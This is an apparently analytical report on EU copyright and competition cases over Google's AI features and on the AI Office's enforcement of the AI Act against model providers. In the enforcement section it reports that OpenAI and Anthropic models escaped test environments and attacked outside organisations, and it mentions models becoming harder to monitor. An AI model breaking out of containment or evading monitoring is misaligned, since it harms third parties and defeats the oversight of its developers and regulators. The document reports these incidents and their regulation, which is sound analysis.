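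A publisher that hasn't opted out of AI training has no licence to sell to a company that only wants to train on its articles. A platform needs a licence for an AI-generated answer only if the answer uses something the right protects. The first case on this to reach the EU's highest court came from a small Hungarian publisher.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton that is free to read and funded by advertising. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and said critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article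 contained none of these details. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size could hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company's lawsuit covers both training and answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. Google-Extended did not exist for the first three and a half months of that period. The company relied only on the press publishers' right and did not claim copyright in its articles.

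The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025, and the hearing took place on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Two of the questions are whether training reproduces press publications and whether the text and data mining exception allows that. The other two are whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce a publication or make it available to the public.

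The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes no funding from interested parties, found the complaint plausible but criticised how the Hungarian court had framed the case. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reference mixes up chatbots, language models and search engines, confuses training with the display of answers, and is inconsistent about whether the case concerns the press publishers' right or authors' copyright. It advises the Court to take the two questions on answers together and to be cautious about the rest.

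They worried more about the economic effect of a hasty ruling, which could push Europe towards a system in which AI companies need licences for everything and those that can afford them are mostly non-European multinationals. They also doubted that licensing alone would guarantee that authors consent or get a fair share of the money, and the French journalists' experience supports that doubt.

Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 and, like the Society, concentrated on the answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives a second reason for setting the training questions aside, besides the lack of evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Szpunar reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that Article 15 covers. He added that the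 text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

If training is not an online use, a publisher cannot rely on the press publishers' right against it, even after opting out. The publisher would again need copyright that its journalists had transferred to it.

### When an answer infringes

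In Szpunar's view, a chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a question can infringe the publisher's right of reproduction in two ways:

- It gets the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall or another effective block on automated collection.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The chatbot also makes the article available to the public if its answers systematically reproduce the article's expression in this way. Bare facts remain free to use, because the right protects the investment in a publication and doesn't give its publisher a monopoly on the news. A paraphrased answer may still be unlawful.

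Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to let chatbots reuse them. Szpunar rejected this argument. Publishers keep their sites open to search engines because they need readers, and Google uses the same crawlers to collect pages for search and for chatbots.

Like Company will probably lose on its own example even if the Court follows Szpunar. According to Rijo, he thought the dolphin answer did not appear to meet the test. The article had no paywall, and it never mentioned a pool, so Gemini can hardly have copied that detail from it. Such errors may harm a publisher's reputation, but the press publishers' right is the wrong remedy for them.

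The test also does not solve much of the publishers' commercial problem. If a chatbot tells a user who won an election, by how many votes and who will form the government, the user may have no reason to open a newspaper article. That answer is hard to challenge because it contains only facts. An answer that follows a long investigation scene by scene is easier to challenge. The right would therefore protect features and reportage better than the short news items that bring in much of a daily paper's traffic.

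Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for an infringing answer if such answers are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. If Google's recitation checker reliably blocks recognisable text, Google can cite it as such a measure, and Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable safeguards. The French screenshots suggest that this needs testing, because some answers from 2023 contained headlines and extracts. Publishers could collect answers themselves, but only Google knows how often the filter fails across all its users.

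The Court has yet to rule.

### Can publishers say no?

Szpunar defended his test partly by arguing that it gives publishers a "strong bargaining position". Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers should be able to sell access if they can block chatbots and sue over recognisable answers.

The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that rest on assumptions about the market, 18 of them without any source. He accepts that several of these assumptions are standard. But Szpunar did not cite any of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between Google and the press since 2020. According to Schrepel, none of these authorities found that publishers could bargain effectively.

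Schrepel's best evidence comes from Szpunar's opinion. In rejecting the implied-consent argument, Szpunar noted that blocking Google's crawlers may affect how a site appears in search results. A publisher that blocks the chatbot therefore risks losing readers, while Google can still base its answer on another newspaper's article.

The objection fits some AI services better than others. Google says that Google-Extended lets a publisher leave the Gemini chatbot without affecting its search listing, and if that works, the publisher loses little by refusing. A company without a search engine cannot punish a refusal by cutting search traffic. Schrepel's argument is strongest for AI summaries in Search, where Google-Extended does not apply. But the point about replacement holds for any provider that can choose among many newspapers, so a publisher may be free to refuse and still have nothing the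 provider needs to buy.

### AI Overviews arrive in France

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, more than a year after bringing the summaries to neighbouring countries. Both appear above the traditional links. French publishers expected to lose visits, while Google has maintained that its AI features make people search more and that it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day.

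On 11 August, APIG announced a complaint to the Autorité. According to La Télé's *Les quotidiens français attaquent Google sur les résumés IA en France* (2026), APIG objected that Google had launched the services before opening transparent talks in good faith and had offered publishers only an update of their existing licence contracts. It said their only alternative was a technical withdrawal that would make their sites less visible. APIG's president, Marc Feuillée, said that publishers were not asking Google to stop innovating.

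APIG asked the Autorité to enforce Google's 2022 commitments (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the complaint to the order the Autorité gave Meta in July. Meta had made no commitments, so the Autorité had to find a likely abuse before issuing that order. With Google, it can check directly whether the company kept its commitments, at least until they expire in July 2027.

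The Bard findings help APIG. In 2024 the Autorité held that Google had breached its commitments, and did so without deciding whether the press publishers' right covers AI. It could reason in the same way about AI Overviews if publishers can refuse the summaries only by damaging the ordinary listing for which Google pays them. The findings give less support to APIG's demand for a separate payment. To get one, publishers may have to show that the summaries use protected expression, and Google can now cite Szpunar's view that facts are free to use.

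On 12 August, the day after APIG's announcement, Journal du Net reported Google's reply that it had updated how it pays the press. This may be the same update that publishers had already found inadequate, since APIG complained about being offered a revised contract. A single revised sum would also raise the same problem as the 2020 Showcase talks, when publishers could not tell how much of Google's offer was for the press publishers' right.

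The effect of any update depends on how much weight it gives the summary. The results page in the earlier example earns 1 euro and has newspapers in three of its ten unpaid links, so it adds 0.30 euros to Google's base for payment. Suppose Google adds a summary based on five sources, two of which are newspapers.

| How the summary counts (invented cases) | Press share of €1 |
|---|---|
| No summary on the page | €0.30 |
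| As one more result, equal to each link | €0.31 |
| As half of the page | €0.35 |

In the second case the publishers gain about a cent. If the summary also reduces visits to their sites, they may lose much more in advertising than they gain from Google.

### The Commission's case and the British rule

In October a coalition of French media publishers also complained to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Burnod's (2026) report of 30 October, *Google AI Overview*.

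The Commission had already opened a formal competition case in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for the two services, and of YouTube videos for AI. It is examining whether Google uses web content without appropriate payment and lets publishers refuse only if they give up their place in Search. It is also examining whether Google's access to this material puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. Google replied that the investigation risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market.

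When the Commission opens formal proceedings under EU competition law, national authorities can no longer apply the EU rules on abuse of dominance to the same case. That may be why APIG based its French complaint on Google's commitments and not on a new accusation of abuse. The division has some advantages for publishers, since the Autorité can act on the commitments Google made in France while the Commission can impose a remedy across the EU. But the Commission has no legal deadline for its decision, and past delays have hurt French publishers.

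The United Kingdom has no press publishers' right, because it left the EU without transposing the directive. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) relies instead on a 2024 law that lets it write rules for individual companies with great and lasting market power. The CMA placed Google's general search services under this regime in October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed a conduct requirement that would let publishers stay in Search while keeping their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of AI models outside Search. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in AI results. Google responded that it was exploring an opt-out for AI features in Search, but warned that new controls must not make Search fragmented or confusing.

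The CMA can set such a rule without proving an abuse, and it can fine a company that disobeys up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The proposed rule, however, lets publishers refuse the use of their content but does not set a price for it. The next table, again with invented figures, shows why being able to refuse may not be enough for one newspaper.

| Newspaper's situation | Yearly income from Google's visitors |
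|---|---|
| Before AI summaries | €10 million |
| Its articles feed the summaries | €7 million |
| It refuses alone and keeps its normal listing | €6.8 million |
| It refuses alone and loses its previews | €4 million |
| All newspapers refuse and keep their listings | €9.5 million |

A newspaper that refuses alone does not win back its lost readers, because Google still shows a summary drawn from other papers. In this example, the newspaper also loses the few visits that the links in the summary had brought it. But the British rule reduces the cost of refusing from 3 million euros to 200,000, which makes a joint refusal much easier to organise. If all the newspapers refuse, Google must either pay them or write summaries without their articles, which it may be able to do from foreign sites, press releases and social media.

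### Presuming that AI companies used the work

A publisher that sues over training has to prove that the provider used its articles, which Like Company could not do. In April 2026 the French Senate adopted a bill that would make such use easier to prove for all holders of copyright and related rights. If evidence makes it plausible that an AI system used a protected work, a court would presume that it did, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The evidence could come from the system's development or from its answers, for example if a chatbot reproduces distinctive passages from a newspaper.

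The argument for the bill is that the provider has the training records and the publisher does not. The same reasoning led France to require platforms to hand over their revenue data. A platform can delay by ignoring that duty until a court or regulator forces it to comply, whereas under the bill's presumption, a provider that stays silent is treated as having used the publisher's content.

One objection is that a provider would have to prove that an article was not among billions of documents. To do so, it might have to open its training data, whose selection it regards as a trade secret, to a competitor or a litigant. A court could appoint an expert to search the data in confidence, much as Google's monitoring trustee saw figures that publishers could not. That would protect the secrets, but the expense would burden a start-up more than Google. A company that builds a product on somebody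 else's model may not have records of the training data.

Too low a threshold could also cause mistakes. A chatbot that can state the facts in an article may have got them from another newspaper, a press agency or a reader's summary. Courts would have to distinguish matching facts from distinctive wording, which is much better evidence of copying, though even a quoted passage may have reached the model through another site.

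The EU directive's text and data mining exception applies across the Union, so critics can also argue that a French presumption would burden companies for copying that the directive permits. Defenders can answer that the bill changes only how use is proved and leaves the exception unchanged.

That answer also shows that the presumption would do little for some publishers. It would establish that a provider had used an article, but not that the use was unlawful. If Szpunar is right about training, the provider could admit the use and rely on the exception, unless the publisher had opted out in time. A publisher that had opted out would still need to know when the provider copied its articles, because Google-Extended, for example, has no effect on models Google has already trained. The bill would help most where a publisher can show a clear, dated opt-out and an AI answer that contains wording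 published after that date.

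## What must providers of general-purpose AI models do, and what bargaining power do they hold?

A publisher that opts out of AI training can rarely tell whether a provider has respected its choice. The EU's 2024 AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most powerful models have additional safety duties. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

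The EU amended the Act that July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It does not change model providers' duties or the fines for breaking them.

### The duties of every provider

Article 53 of the Act gives all providers of general-purpose AI models four main duties:

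1. Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. Providers may protect their trade secrets.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs from text and data mining.
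4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under an open licence and publish its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most powerful.

None of the four duties requires providers to pay rightholders. A provider that respects every opt-out and publishes its summary complies with Article 53 even if it has never paid a newspaper. The Act does not require it to negotiate with publishers or tell them what it earns from their work.

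The summary is also of limited use to publishers. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, a provider lists the top 10 percent of the domain names from which it collected web content, ranked by how much it took from each. If a provider collected pages from a million sites, it would list 100,000, and a local weekly newspaper ranked 300,000th would not appear. A publisher that does appear learns that the provider used its site, but not which articles.

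Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many providers have published only cursory summaries, or none.

### The most powerful models

The Act has a second set of duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk when a provider used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model. The Commission's concerns include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

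Under Article 55, providers of these models must also:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

### What the AI Office can do

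The Act spreads the Commission's powers over several articles.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers and acts through the AI Office |
| 89 and 90 | The Office monitors providers, takes complaints from companies that build on their models and receives warnings from a panel of independent scientists |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information |
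| 92 | It evaluates a model, itself or through independent experts, and demands access to it |
| 93 | It can ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can make a provider's commitments binding |
| 94 | Providers have procedural rights, such as a hearing |
| 101 | The Commission fines providers that break their duties, ignore a request or measure, or refuse access |

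The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor 2026). The 15 million euro limit applies to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a start-up with a turnover of 50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of it. Alphabet's maximum, based on its 2022 turnover, would be about 8 billion euros.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can use these powers. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how officials test the model. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. Before fining a provider, the Commission must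 send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar draft from October that would affect Google's and Meta's AI services.

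The Office's powers over models are weaker than its new powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The July amendments put the Office in charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials overseeing these systems can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The rules on models mention periodic penalties but set no rate or conditions for them, and they don't allow officials to inspect premises.

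A provider with a turnover of 36.5 billion euros a year, or 100 million a day, could face a periodic penalty of up to 5 million euros a day for breaking a rule on AI systems. If it fails to publish a training summary, the Commission can only impose a fine, of up to 1.095 billion euros. The daily penalty would take 219 days to reach that sum, but it would start to add up on the first day, without waiting for the outcome of a long case.

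The dates on which the rules apply depend on when a provider first placed the model on the EU market.

| Model first placed on the EU market | Duties apply from | Commission can enforce from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| On or after 2 August 2025 | Date of release | 2 August 2026 |

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the duties applied to newer models for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine. PPC Land reports a later date for older models. That extra time matters little for the strongest models, because the leading companies release new ones several times a year.

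### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers soon after models from two companies had attacked other organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Yet Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification arrived after the post.

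The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. Now it expected providers to have their documents ready, and it asked additional questions of those whose models carry systemic risk.

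Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. It chose those that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. This was the most useful step so far for publishers, because the Act's copyright duties were among the first the Office tried to enforce. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it.

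In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

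Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months with these powers, the Commission had not fined a model provider.

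A small staff may be one reason for the slow start. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) says the new team has 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for these models by 2030. The July amendments promise the Office "adequate resources", but only within the normal EU budget procedure, so they do not guarantee it any money.

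### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are broad, and the Act relies on a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The copyright chapter comes closest to what publishers want, though it does not commit signatories to pay for content. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data, to follow robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs, and to take measures against answers that infringe copyright. They must also name a contact for complaints from rightholders.

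The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

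A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties as one that signs. Signatories can point to the Code to show compliance, while other companies must show the Commission in some other way that they meet the duties. xAI therefore has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for every duty that applies to its models. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

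Signing the Code gives a provider limited protection. The July regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still fine a signatory that breaks Article 53. But a provider that follows the Code has a good argument about what the Act's vaguer words require, and the Commission would find it awkward to call measures it approved inadequate. Providers can therefore influence enforcement by helping to draft the Code, though Meta gave up some of the benefit by refusing to sign.

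### What providers can bargain over

Providers can negotiate over what counts as meeting their duties, but not over whether the duties apply. The Act does not precisely define a "sufficiently detailed" training-data summary or "adequate" cybersecurity. It also lets the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting measures, and accept commitments instead. A provider's bargaining power affects what the Commission accepts, how fast it moves and whether it uses its strongest sanctions.

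Some of the providers' bargaining power comes from how few companies make the strongest models. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. There is good evidence for this, because independent testers compare models continually. If a regulator took one of these models off the European market, European firms would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere could still use.

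But the three also compete with each other. If the Commission restricted one provider's model, many customers could switch to another within weeks, and the restricted company would bear most of the loss. Customers could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading models. That delay may hardly matter for summarising documents or answering customers, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where attackers may already have the newer model. The providers have more bargaining power when they all object to the same rule than any of them has alone.

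### Delaying products in Europe

Technology companies have often launched AI products late in the EU or kept them out. Google brought Bard to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its first release and after the Irish data protection authority had raised concerns. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for very large platforms, but it released them there the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its new models that handle images and text in the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models of this kind excluded companies based in the EU.

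These delays are well documented, but they are weaker evidence of bargaining power than they first appear. None was a protest against Article 53 or 55. Most concerned data protection or the Digital Markets Act, and the companies had reasons to blame regulation for delays that may partly have had other causes. It is also hard to find a case where a delay made the EU drop a rule.

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data.

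The threat to leave the EU is much less credible than the threat to delay. Suppose a provider makes a profit of 2 billion euros a year from EU customers, and a new model would add 400 million. Leaving for a year would cost it 2 billion. Holding back the new model for three months would cost 100 million, because customers would keep paying for the old one. If complying cost 50 million, both leaving and delaying would cost the provider more than complying, but it might still delay if it expected a softer rule in return or feared that other countries would copy the EU.

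A delay is also riskier when a rival does not delay too. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that waits three months may lose customers there to a competitor that complied.

### What only the provider knows

The best-supported source of providers' bargaining power is information. Only the provider knows exactly what it trained a model on, what its internal tests found and how often its safeguards failed. Thin training summaries, the documents that the AI Office found insufficient and Benifei's complaint all suggest that outsiders lack this information.

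Three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter in November asking EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, and they want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. The signatories favour strict regulation, but their description of the system is accurate. For instance, whether a model counts as carrying systemic risk depends partly on the provider's own calculation of the computing power used.

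A provider that withholds information risks more than it would in an ordinary lawsuit. The Commission can demand documents, test the model with the same access as an employee, and fine the provider for a misleading answer. According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It may learn more from an employee who knows that a company ignored opt-outs than from any summary.

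These powers help more with safety than with copyright. Officials can test whether a model will write harmful software by asking it to, but its answers are much weaker evidence that it was trained on a particular newspaper. Officials need the training records to establish that, and the Office depends on the provider to have kept them and to hand them over.

### Models that never reach the market

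The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. A company may therefore use a powerful model internally for months while it is unclear whether the AI Office has the authority to supervise it.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this matters, because only the company knows how far its internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. The summer's attacks at least show that a model can harm outsiders during a company's own tests.

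Unreleased models strengthen a provider's bargaining position. When the provider and the regulator discuss rules for the next generation of models, only the provider knows what is coming. It can also use unreleased models in its own research, and so benefit from them without selling anything in Europe.

The October inquiries will test how far the exemption reaches. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Legal experts doubted that it does, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

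The wording of the Act supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duties began only at release. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on Hugging Face had real victims. However, the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and the companies had planned none. The Commission's case is easier if the provider already has a model on the EU market, because Article 55 applies to that model. It would be hardest against a company that kept all its models internal.

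Providers also lose out by keeping a model secret, because an unreleased model brings in no subscriptions and a rival may release one almost as good. Companies that need income to pay for computing power cannot keep their best models private for long unless they find another use for them.

### Governments and firms that depend on the models

Providers could also gain bargaining power if public services and businesses relied on their models so heavily that regulators hesitated to restrict them. European governments are moving toward such reliance. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service that would bring OpenAI's models to the German public sector. Security agencies also have reason to want the strongest models, because these can find software weaknesses before attackers do.

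This source of bargaining power has the least evidence behind it. An announcement does not show that an administration would stop working without the service, and there is no public example of the Commission sparing a model provider for that reason. How hard it is to switch depends on how a customer uses the model. An office that drafts letters with one can probably change supplier in a few days, whereas a company that has built hundreds of automated tasks around one model would have to test them all again.

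The Commission can also choose a milder measure, such as ordering a provider to fix a fault or publish a missing document, which does not interrupt anyone's service. Other people's dependence on a model would therefore protect its provider mainly against having to withdraw it.

### Support from Washington

The American government has taken the companies' side against European digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American firms. Since the leading model providers are American and Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from American companies, carrying out that threat could affect far more than the firm under investigation.

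The effect of such threats is less clear. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros over its advertising technology, despite the warning. According to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner had first held up the decision for several days. That suggests American pressure can affect timing and perhaps the size of a fine, but one case is weak evidence. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as many European companies had also wanted, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

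The political support may also be weakening. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, a win partly due to voters' worries about AI and data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress but warned that this would take time. But Trump remains president and largely controls trade policy.

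The AI Office does not need the US government's consent to send questions or test a model, and a company that refuses to answer does not have a sympathetic case. Trade threats are more likely to matter when the Commission has to decide whether to impose a large fine or take an American model off the market. The Commission had not reached either decision by early December 2026.

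## Which lessons carry over to AI regulators?

Few scholars or officials have compared the French cases against Google with the enforcement of the AI Act. The lawyers Lydia Mendola, Chiara Marchisotti and Vittoria Dagnino come closest, in MediaLaws' *Google vs. Publishers*. They infer from the Bard findings that rightholders may have no way to refuse AI training without harming their other interests, and ask whether companies should need consent before training on a work. Joel Christoph, writing in Lawfare, likens the commitments that the AI Act allows to those in EU competition law. But his precedent is the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, and he does not discuss the press.

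Published arguments against the comparison are just as hard to find, so its weak points have had little scrutiny. The French record suggests seven lessons, most of which need some adjustment to fit AI models.

### Specify the data in advance

France's 2019 law required platforms to give publishers the information they needed to value their right, but it didn't list that information or set a deadline. In the 2020 talks, Google sent its figures for Google News and Discover only days before the talks had to end. Google's 2022 commitments included both a list and deadlines. Google still failed to produce reports for specialist titles on larger sites, but this time the Autorité could prove a breach just by showing that the reports were missing.

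The AI Act sets a template for the training summary and lists what the technical documentation must contain. Any other information a provider must supply depends on the individual request. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires each request to state its purpose, the information needed, the fines for a bad answer and the deadline, which the Commission chooses each time.

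A fixed list can become outdated in a field that changes this fast. A list from 2025 would probably not have covered how often a company's models had attacked outsiders during tests, which the Commission wanted to know a year later. A company can also follow a list without giving useful information. Google, for example, sent publishers data reports and then left most of the figures out of its price calculation.

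But the list can stay open. Google's commitments also let publishers ask further questions, which Google must answer within 15 days, and Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office could publish a standard first request with a standard deadline and add questions as new risks appear, without a new law.

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for very large platforms, lets the Commission specify one company's duties in a binding decision. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two sets of such measures on 16 July, one of which covers how Google must share search data with rival search engines. The AI Act has no similar procedure for settling the details with one provider before a dispute.

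### Let the regulator measure for itself

Accuracy, the monitoring trustee, could not reproduce Google's offers and depended on Google for information. Some of the best evidence on Bard came from simply using it, as APIG and the investigators did.

The AI Office can test models in a similar way, though the European Commission's *Article 92* attaches conditions. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before testing a model to check compliance, it must also find the provider's information insufficient, so a company could delay a test by sending thousands of plausible pages. That condition does not apply when the Office investigates systemic risk.

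The European Commission also chooses its own experts, whereas Google paid Accuracy. Under the procedural rules of July 2026, it must consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share. The provider can object to an expert who seems biased.

The French tests suggest that a regulator can do useful work even if a few dozen officials will never know a model as well as the company that built it. Google said that its opt-out label kept a site's articles out of Bard, and one question about TF1 was enough to cast doubt on that. Checking a company's claim is easier than finding every danger the company has missed, though a test that finds nothing may give false comfort.

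The objection is stronger for training data, because the Office depends on records that the provider may not have kept. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added in July 2026, lets the Office order companies to keep data and documents, but only for AI systems that it supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the model. The Office has no such power over records of the model itself, which include the training records.

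### Set a date for the end of talks

For more than two years after the Autorité ordered Google to negotiate, nobody could set a price if the talks failed. German publishers are still waiting for a price after four years.

This lesson still seems relevant under the AI Act, which doesn't say when the Commission's talks with an AI provider must end. The Commission can end them with a decision, whereas a publisher and a platform are private parties who need a third to settle their dispute. But the "structured dialogue" that may precede a request for information, access or measures is optional and has no time limit. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if these are not sufficient.

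Officials rarely decide that talks have failed while they still expect another meeting to be useful. According to PPC Land's account of a Digital Markets Act decision against Google, the Commission met the company ten times on one subject between April 2024 and July 2025, but Google did not change the measures it had adopted in March 2024.

A fixed end date could push the Commission into a hasty decision on a difficult technical question. It could also lead providers to wait for the deadline before offering anything. The Commission could reduce both risks by limiting a dialogue to, say, six months and extending it only with published reasons. People outside the talks would then at least know about any extension.

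The lesson about payment carries over unchanged, but it applies to copyright law, because the AI Act does not deal with payment.

### Accept promises only if a breach is cheap to prove

Debroux points out that the Autorité did not "technically" sanction Google for an abuse in either decision, despite fines totalling 750 million euros. It had to show only that Google had disobeyed orders or broken its commitments. How hard that was depended on how each obligation was worded. The investigators could easily prove that a report was missing, but to show that an offer was not "objective", they had to analyse Google's whole formula.

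The AI Act uses commitments more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can make a provider's promises binding if its model carries systemic risk and the promises would reduce that risk. The Commission could not use this procedure to make a provider respect publishers' opt-outs.

Proving that a provider broke a commitment may also help the Commission less than it helped the Autorité. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists what it can fine a model provider for: breaking the Act's provisions, answering requests badly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access. Broken commitments are not on the list. The Commission could argue that a commitment under Article 93 counts as a requested measure. It could also reopen the case and prove that the provider had broken the underlying duty, but it would then lose the shortcut that made the French fines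 possible. The rules for AI systems don't have this gap, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* names a broken commitment as a ground for a fine.

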